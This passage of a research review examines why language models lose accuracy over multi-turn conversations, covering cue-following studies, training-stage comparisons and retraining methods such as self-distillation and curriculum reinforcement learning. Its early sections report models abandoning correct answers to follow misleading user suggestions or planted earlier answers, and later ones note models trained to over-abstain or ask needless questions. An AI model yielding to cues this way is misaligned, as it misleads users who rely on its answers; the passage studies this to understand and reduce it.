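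The behaviour appears in chat format after very little training. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue. On questions chosen because Llama's finished assistant had switched its answer, the new model chose the cued option 86% to 94% of the time. Tulu 3's SFT model, which was fine-tuned from the same base on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had a similar effect.

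Example conversations had part of the same effect without any training. Putting eight ordinary exchanges before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. Another comparison used 41 test items, which paired 11 questions with different misleading cues. Without a cue, the model could answer all the questions correctly, whether or not the preceding exchanges had user and assistant markers. With a cue, it switched its answer on 46% of the items when the exchanges had markers, and on none when the same text had no markers. Using example conversations to test a base model therefore changes how much the model relies on what is already in the prompt.

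### Whether user suggestions and earlier answers work the same way

The October study also looked for the parts of each model that respond to cues. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the state they had without the cue reversed between 69% and 92% of the switches. The researchers then chose the heads using every cue except fake earlier answers, and tested them on that cue. Resetting the heads still reversed 98% of those switches in Llama 3.1 8B and 60% in Gemma 2 9B.

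That fits the idea that assistant training can make a model more responsive to both the user and its own earlier text, because many of the same components handle both. The July study also found that in Llama, the internal change that accompanied giving in to a fake earlier answer pointed partly in the opposite direction from the change that accompanied giving in to a user's suggestion. The two results don't conflict, because shared heads can carry different signals.

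To test whether assistant training had created these heads, the researchers copied some of the heads' weights from the base model into Tulu 3's SFT model. The modified model chose the cued option 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. This suggests that pretraining had already produced what those weights contribute, although assistant training may also have changed the rest of the model, which the copying left as it was.

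The evidence on preference training is thinner. In Zephyr, which was trained with SFT and then DPO, a user's suggestion raised the probability of the wrong option by 5.4 points more after SFT than before. DPO added another 4.9 points, but that increase could be due to chance. The final stage of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. The effect of fake earlier answers grew by 1.5 to 4.9 points in the four models tested. No rater judges replies at that stage, so the increase can't come from people preferring complete-looking answers.

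These results favour the view that models learn to build on existing text in pretraining and that SFT makes them do so in chat. But the questions were multiple-choice, with everything in the prompt, and the cue indicated which wrong option to choose. The same heads had a much smaller effect on open questions, where resetting them reversed 16% of the wrong answers in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama. A draft program based on a guess may therefore influence the model's output through other parts of the model.

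### Second-turn scores after SFT and DPO

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) also compares SFT with preference training. Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose which instructions to obey when a platform, a developer and a user disagree. To check that it remained a good assistant, they tested it on the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench. In the second turn, the model has to change or extend its first answer, for example by rewriting a travel post so that every sentence starts with A. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10.

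| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | First turn | Second turn | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 7.88 | 6.84 | 1.04 |
| With unused tokens added, no training | 8.03 | 6.79 | 1.24 |
| SFT | 7.96 | 6.51 | 1.45 |
| SFT, then standard DPO | 8.10 | 6.63 | 1.48 |
| SFT, then weighted DPO (bilateral) | 8.30 | 6.55 | 1.75 |
| SFT, then weighted DPO (linear) | 8.00 | 6.23 | 1.78 |

The weighted versions of DPO require a wider margin between the good and bad replies when the conflicting instructions differ greatly in rank. The bilateral version also takes into account the rank of the instruction that the other would override.

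Bolliger and Jäger suggest that DPO teaches the model to commit to its first answer and resist revising it. Their results for standard DPO do little to support this. Most of the widening in the drop had already happened after SFT, and standard DPO left the drop almost unchanged while slightly raising the second-turn score, from 6.51 to 6.63. The weighted versions did widen the drop, but a further version with linear weighting and only three ranks of instruction had a drop of 1.41, slightly smaller than after SFT alone.

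Even the effect of SFT is doubtful. The first two rows are practically the same model, because the 12 added tokens never appear in the MT-Bench prompts, yet their drops differ by 0.20, almost as much as the 0.21 that SFT added to the drop in the second row. With 80 questions and one training run per version, a change of that size could easily be noise. The starting model had already been through Meta's own SFT and preference training, so the experiment shows how another round of training on single-turn examples affects a finished assistant. It can't show what caused the original drop of about one point, some of which may reflect harder second questions.

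The other comparisons between the two stages suggest that the failure to ask questions and the failure to combine details develop differently during training. In *Grounding Gaps*, Mistral's agreement with people about when to ask a follow-up question fell steadily during DPO but showed no trend during SFT. In TurnWise, Olmo 3 had its largest multi-turn gap after SFT, and DPO on single-turn data narrowed it. If both patterns hold up, preference training discourages questions more than it makes models lose track of a conversation.

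### What reasoning training changes

Reasoning models do well on several of the narrower tests. They show little bias toward either the user or the assistant, and Qwen3 stopped repeating its earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test when reasoning was turned on. But in the sharded test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much of their performance as the other models.

How these models reach neutrality may help explain the difference. Pan and colleagues read 100 samples of reasoning from each of two models, QwQ-32B and a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. QwQ-32B treated the task as finding the latest value, whoever had stated it, in 88 samples, and the Llama model did so in 65. In some of these samples, the model first searched for a hidden pattern in the values. The models rarely decided explicitly to trust one side.

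"The latest statement wins" is a good rule for tracking a chair whose colour keeps changing. In a sharded conversation, the same rule would leave an assistant's guess in place until the user addressed that point. The assistant's draft is also often the latest and most complete statement of what the program or query should do. Pan and colleagues did not test such conversations, so the link between the two results is only a possibility.

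Reasoning also helps more with arithmetic than with knowledge questions. When Gupta and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B reason before answering, the share of correct arithmetic answers that it abandoned because of a misleading cue fell from 84% to 10%. For knowledge questions, the share fell only from 92% to 64%. A model can check arithmetic by redoing it, which isn't possible for a fact it has only partly learned.

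Being able to recalculate the answer is apparently not enough, because the sharded maths problems could also be solved from scratch using the user's messages. But those messages are spread over several turns, whereas each arithmetic problem in the cue study was given in full in one prompt.

Reasoning training gives models little obvious incentive to collect details from several turns or ask for a missing one. A problem with a checkable answer normally contains everything needed to solve it. The reward comes from solving it, so a model that stopped to ask a question would get no reward. Critics see the same weakness in preference training, although reasoning training doesn't depend on which replies people prefer.

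### Following one open model through its training

Laban and colleagues ran the sharded test on finished assistants, so their results can't show at which stage the losses began. Running it on every published version of one open model would be more direct, and Olmo 3 is well suited to this. Karouzos and colleagues used 13 of its 7B checkpoints, all descended from the same base model:

- the base model itself
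- three stages of the Think line, which learns to reason at length (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning)
- the same three stages of the Instruct line, which answers directly
- six RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning

The RL-Zero models are especially useful because they had no SFT or preference training. If they handled details given in stages well but the Think models did not, the likely cause would be the SFT examples or preference data used to train the Think models, rather than reinforcement learning.

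Karouzos and colleagues studied how training reduces the variety of a model's answers. Their results show why naming the stage at which a change appears does not explain the change. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
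| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93 |

DPO removed much more variety in the Instruct line than in the Think line, but the Think models had less variety left by then, and the two lines used different preference data. Similarly, a sharded loss that first appeared at DPO in one line could come from that line's preference data or from the state of the model before DPO. For the preference-training account to hold, the loss would have to appear at DPO in both lines.

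SFT for the Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT model, which has already been trained on more than two million examples of reasoning. The step from the base model to Instruct SFT therefore combines training on reasoning with training to answer directly. The step from the base model to Think SFT is easier to interpret because it includes only the reasoning training.

GSM8K would be a sensible place to begin. Laban and colleagues have split its problems into shards, Karouzos and colleagues found negligible overlap between the benchmark and Olmo 3's post-training data, and the base model can solve most of the problems at least some of the time. HumanEval, one source of the sharded Python tasks, overlaps more with the training data.

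An experiment would need to test each checkpoint on the conversations both in chat format and as plain transcripts, since the cue studies reached opposite conclusions about Llama depending on the format. A large drop in the base model's performance on the transcripts would point to pretraining. If the drop appeared only in chat format after SFT, it would be more likely that assistant training had caused an existing tendency to appear in conversation.

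## Whether further training removes the failures

Retraining experiments are better at showing that a failure is avoidable than at showing what caused it. If researchers retrain a model without changing its architecture and it then does as well in conversation as on single prompts, the architecture did not make the failure inevitable. But this result doesn't show that preference training caused the failure, because the new training may have taught something that no earlier stage covered, or overridden a habit from pretraining. If the retraining doesn't work, the experiment shows even less, because the researchers may have used the wrong data.

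Some experiments test the cause more directly by training two copies of a model on the same conversations, changing only which replies count as good.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

To give clarifying questions credit for the answers they lead to, Zhang and colleagues changed how preference pairs get their labels. They used short factual questions, many of which had more than one accepted answer. Their labelling procedure has four steps:

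1. The model writes several candidate replies, which can include clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. For each accepted answer, a simulated user who wants that answer responds to each clarifying question.
3. The model reads the response and gives a final answer.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The higher-scoring candidate in a pair becomes the preferred reply for DPO.

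If a question has $k$ different accepted answers, a direct answer can satisfy only one user in $k$, while a good clarifying question can help the assistant satisfy all of them.

To test these labels, the researchers used SFT to teach three base models to ask clarifying questions, then ran DPO. One version used the future-turn labels, and another used the same pairs of replies with labels from a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for how well the final answers matched the ones users expected.

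| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT to ask a question | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| SFT to ask, then DPO with single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| SFT to ask, then DPO with future-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Future-turn labels beat single-turn labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points, but every pair in this comparison consisted of two clarifying questions. The result therefore shows that the single-turn reward model was poor at recognising a useful question, not that it favoured answers over questions. Single-turn labels also did little harm compared with SFT alone, raising the score in two models and lowering it by 0.6 points in the third.

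In another experiment, the models could choose whether to ask or answer. DPO with future-turn labels raised the share of cases in which Llama 2 asked from 12% to 56%, with smaller increases in the other two models. However, Llama 2 was only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. Its choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random.

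The simulated users may also have been too helpful. Asking clarifying questions raised Llama 3's score even on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues see this as a further benefit of clarification, but the simulated user, unlike most real users who ask factual questions, knows the expected answer and can steer the model towards it. The researchers threw out responses that contained the answer, though subtler hints could have remained.

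### Rewarding a reply for the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this idea to longer conversations about writing, programming and maths. They score a reply $m_j$ by simulating how the conversation might continue:

$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h_j, m_j)}\big[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\big].$$

Here $h_j$ is the conversation before the reply, $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a simulated continuation, usually of only a few turns to save computation. The reward for the whole conversation is

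$$R^* = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}},$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ measures success at the task, the middle term penalises long conversations, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's rating of qualities such as how engaging the assistant was. This is a practical version of the conversation-level objective in the case against single-turn rating.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

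| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Documents (similarity to target) | Code (tests passed, %) | Maths (accuracy, %) | Interactivity, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| CollabLLM, trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report that training improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the best baseline, which amounts to gains of 1.8 to 4.0 points. The trained model still failed most of the maths and programming tasks. The large rise in interactivity is less surprising, because the reward included a language model's rating of it.

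The test most relevant to the incentive argument compares this reward with three that score only the next reply. On the document task, looking one to three turns ahead produced better documents and shorter conversations than any of those three. The two kinds of reward can favor different replies, as in an example from the programming task. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes it immediately, but also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another first asks what the user needs. A language model judging helpfulness rated the immediate code higher. The reward that looked ahead was much higher for the questions, which led to code that passed every test.

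The effect of the training carried over to a new task. After training only on programming conversations, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions about written passages, compared with 16% for the original Llama. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%, so it had partly learned to ask more often whether or not it needed to.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people each write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. People took longest with the model that was only prompted to ask questions, and one participant complained that it asked the same ones "over and over". This is good evidence that people can benefit from an assistant trained to look ahead. But participants judged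 their own documents, and Zheng and colleagues found that being asked questions can make people overconfident in the quality of a result.

CollabLLM's training did not improve its ability to combine details. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on sharded tasks in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, and it scored 43.3% in maths and 21.4% in code, compared with 44.3% and 22.3% for the original Llama. This suggests that learning to ask questions and learning to combine details require different training. The scores don't show that CollabLLM failed at what it was trained to do, because the sharded test gives little credit for asking questions.

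### Rewarding a model for waiting

Another approach trains a model to hold back its answer until it has enough information. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), most of the multi-turn training conversations supply every shard, and the model earns a reward of 1 if its last answer is correct. By default, a tenth of these conversations stop early, and the model earns that reward only if it abstains. The conversation doesn't show whether another message is coming, so the rewards encourage the model to check at each turn whether it can solve the problem yet.

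At first, a model rarely succeeds in a long conversation, so it gets few rewards to learn from. The researchers therefore start with complete problems, move on to conversations with two shards, and gradually increase the number to five. The model advances when its average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems.

Training on maths and programming conversations raised Qwen3-8B's sharded score from 62.6% to 75.1% of its concatenated score, averaged over four tasks. When the user had not yet given enough information, the model correctly abstained 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. It also improved on tasks absent from its training data, from 46.1 to 63.2 on sharded SQL but only from 48.5 to 52.3 on tool calls.

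The balance between the two rewards matters a great deal, as the results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show.

| Share of training conversations that reward abstaining | Sharded score as % of concatenated score | Correct abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model better at combining details but less likely to wait for missing ones. No rater was involved, so raters' preference for replies that look complete can't explain the change. A training setup that never rewards waiting can apparently discourage it by itself. Too large a reward for abstaining made the model abstain even when it had all the information it needed.

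Waiting is also less useful than asking, because a model that only abstains does not tell the user what is missing. This doesn't matter in the sharded test, where the next detail arrives anyway, but a real user might not know what to add.

### Teaching a model to match its own single-prompt answers

A model that fails on a sharded task can often solve it from a single prompt, so it can serve as its own teacher. *Found in Conversation* trains models this way in two stages. The first uses SFT to teach the model to wait or ask for a missing detail at intermediate turns, and to answer at the last turn. The final answers in the training data are mostly correct solutions that the model itself produced from concatenated prompts.

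In the second stage, a "student" copy of the model goes through the conversation turn by turn and writes its own intermediate replies. A frozen "teacher" copy sees all the shards in one prompt. Both then assign probabilities to each token of an answer that the teacher wrote, and training reduces the difference between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t \in Y} D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{student}}\big).$$

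$Y$ is the set of token positions in the answer, and $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. The loss covers only the final answer, because earlier in the conversation the teacher would have information that the user had not yet given the student.

The table shows maths accuracy before and after training. The last column divides the new sharded score by the original concatenated score.

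| Model | Concatenated, before | Sharded, before | Sharded, after | Single-prompt performance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92% |

Training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap. It also lowered the smallest model's concatenated score by 7.6 points, while the other models' performance on single prompts changed little.

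Some of the improvement came from the models attempting an answer more often. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B never attempted one in 22.2% of conversations, even after receiving the last detail. Training cut this to 3.3%. If the extra answers were right as often as its other answers, they account for about half of its 27-point gain. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same calculation gives only about a sixth of the gain.

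In an ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, SFT alone raised the sharded score from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding distillation with intermediate replies from a fixed collection raised it to 60.0. Having the student generate those replies itself made a larger difference, raising the score to 71.7. Instructions were much less reliable than training. Telling the models not to answer until the user had stated every value raised Phi-4's score to 67.9 but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's to 31.3.

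The trained models also did well on SQL and tool calls, but only after a little more SFT on each task, using 45 to 201 examples. Llama 3.1 8B's sharded score rose from 31.4 to 62.0 in SQL and from 45.0 to 84.9 in tool calls. How much of the improvement carried over from maths is unclear. On tool calls, Phi-4 even beat its original single-prompt scores, which the researchers attribute to the extra examples teaching it the required format. Fine-tuning models without the maths training on the same examples would separate the effect of the maths training from that of the examples.

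### Combining details without learning to wait

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, use self-distillation without training the model to wait or ask. The student writes the final answer after a normal sharded conversation, including any wrong guesses it made along the way. The teacher, which sees the original full prompt, then scores each token that the student wrote. The loss averages

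$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{\text{student}} \,\|\, p^{\text{teacher}}\big) = \sum_v p^{\text{student}}(v)\log\frac{p^{\text{student}}(v)}{p^{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

over the tokens of the answer, where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is large when the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher considers unlikely, such as a figure left over from an early guess.

Training on maths conversations raised Qwen3-8B's sharded maths score from 65.9 to 82.5, while its full-setting score stayed at 90.2. The gain closed about three-quarters of the gap to its concatenated score, roughly as much as *Found in Conversation* did for some models. A model can therefore recover while still guessing, if it learns to abandon its guesses when the details arrive.

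Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a wrong solution, attributed to the assistant, to complete maths problems. The original model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, but the trained model's fell only to 89.3%. The trained model still used earlier assistant replies when it needed them. On problems that required information from one, it scored 82.5%, the same as on the original sharded problems.

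The better a model recovers from a wrong guess, the less it gains by asking a clarifying question first. In the Georgia example, guessing was the better policy if more than 75% of the value could be recovered after a wrong guess. Training raised the ratio of Qwen3-8B's sharded maths score to its full score, a rough stand-in for that share, from 0.73 to 0.91. By this measure, the trained model should guess and let the user correct it, provided the user notices the mistake.

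### What more ordinary training achieves

Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B in more conventional ways. They trained one version with SFT on final answers to the same conversations. They trained another with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They rewarded this version for correct answers to problems from the same maths source.

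| Training of Qwen3-8B | Sharded maths | Sharded code, tool calls and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 48.8 |
| SFT | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| Self-distillation | 82.5 | 68.0 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the gains outside maths to a general ability to rely on what the user said. But SFT also produced most of those gains, without improving maths. Practice at answering at the end of a conversation may therefore explain much of the transfer, which fits the view that models have been trained on too little conversation. The choice of training objective made more difference in maths.

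Self-distillation helped the other models less in maths. Qwen3-4B gained only 1.7 points in maths, although its average for code, tool calls and SQL rose by 22.8, more than Qwen3-8B's 19.2. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.0 points in maths and an average of 15.4 on the other three tasks.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for answers to which the original model would assign a high probability if given the complete instruction. They had observed that models tend to repeat the reasoning in their previous reply, whether or not it was right. They used GPT-4o to trace the source of wrong final answers, and it attributed 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies. That figure depends on one model's judgment, but it is consistent with the experiments that edited the conversation history.

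Their method raised Qwen2.5 7B's sharded maths score from 63.8 to 85.7. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 80.3, and across four models this simpler reward produced about half to three-quarters of the full gain. In a second test, the user began with false values and corrected them later. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 66.9% to 83.6%, slightly more than the full method did. DPO lowered it to 52.2% even though the preferred reply in each pair was correct, so preference training can evidently make a model worse at handling corrections.

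### How far the gains extend beyond the simulations

Most of these methods learn from conversations that resemble the test. *Found in Conversation*, for example, trains on school maths problems from the same source as the test problems, split into shards by the same procedure. Its simulated user always cooperates. In a small check, the researchers instead had the user state false values and later correct them. After training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5% with this user, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems with a cooperative one. The result is encouraging, but the user still said plainly what was wrong.

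CollabLLM was studied with real users but did not improve sharded scores, and none of the sharded-test methods has comparable evidence from real users. So it is unclear whether a model that combines shards well would also be more useful to someone who changes their mind, gives vague answers or leaves out a detail altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address cases where the model must ask for missing information.

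### Why a cure doesn't identify the cause

The results make a purely architectural explanation of the sharded losses unlikely, at least in small models. Several of the methods freeze the original weights and train only small additional matrices, which developers can merge into the weights afterwards without changing the network's design. In self-distillation, the model also learns from its own single-prompt behaviour, so it must already have been able to do the tasks. The gains from Liu and colleagues' mediator, which changed no weights, support the same conclusion.

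It is hard to identify the original cause of the failures from the success of these methods, because a method that addresses several possible causes at once can succeed whichever explanation is right. They give models practice in conversation, as the data explanation recommends and as the synthetic conversations in TurnWise did. Many also teach models to abandon wrong guesses, which would help if the failures came from building on earlier output. Some judge a reply by what happens later in the conversation, as critics of single-turn rating propose.

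In controlled comparisons, Zhang et al. and Wu et al. both found that judging replies by later outcomes works better than judging them in isolation. But if single-turn rewards caused the original failures, adding them should make a model worse, and these experiments offer little evidence of that. After training on single-turn labels, the quality of clarifying questions was about the same as after SFT. Rewarding only correct answers did make Qwen3-1.7B abstain less often, but that reward was not based on preferences.

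Most of the experiments also started from assistants that had already had preference training. They show that further training can change those assistants, but not whether the same models would have asked more questions or combined details better without the original preference training. Zhang and colleagues started from base models, but their test with single-turn labels never required the model to choose between asking and answering.

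### Frontier models and very long tasks

The largest model that these studies retrained has 14 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues note that substantially larger and closed models remain untested. Outside researchers can't apply self-distillation to a closed model because they can't change its weights. Its developers could, and may already do something similar, but we can't tell from the smaller sharded losses of recent models how those models were trained.

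Long tasks provide indirect evidence about frontier models, because completing one requires a model to keep building on code and results that it produced earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes such tasks half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR's original results showed leading models' time horizons doubling every four months, and the update added tasks that should take people far longer.

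Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and any mistake is fatal. To succeed half the time, a model could make a mistake on only about 0.07% of steps. So a model that often completes long tasks must either make very few serious mistakes or recover from many of them. Relying on its own earlier output therefore doesn't inevitably make a model fail. But failed tests and error messages make recovery easier in programming than in a chat.

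Training may favour this kind of work too. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. It is often hard to check whether a question was worth asking, for the same reasons. In METR's tests, models also did worse on work that required judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

METR specifies its tasks at the start, so a long time horizon is little evidence that a model can get missing details from a user. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will handle details well when they arrive in stages. In Tack and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-5.5 did much worse at web research when the user revealed the details gradually.
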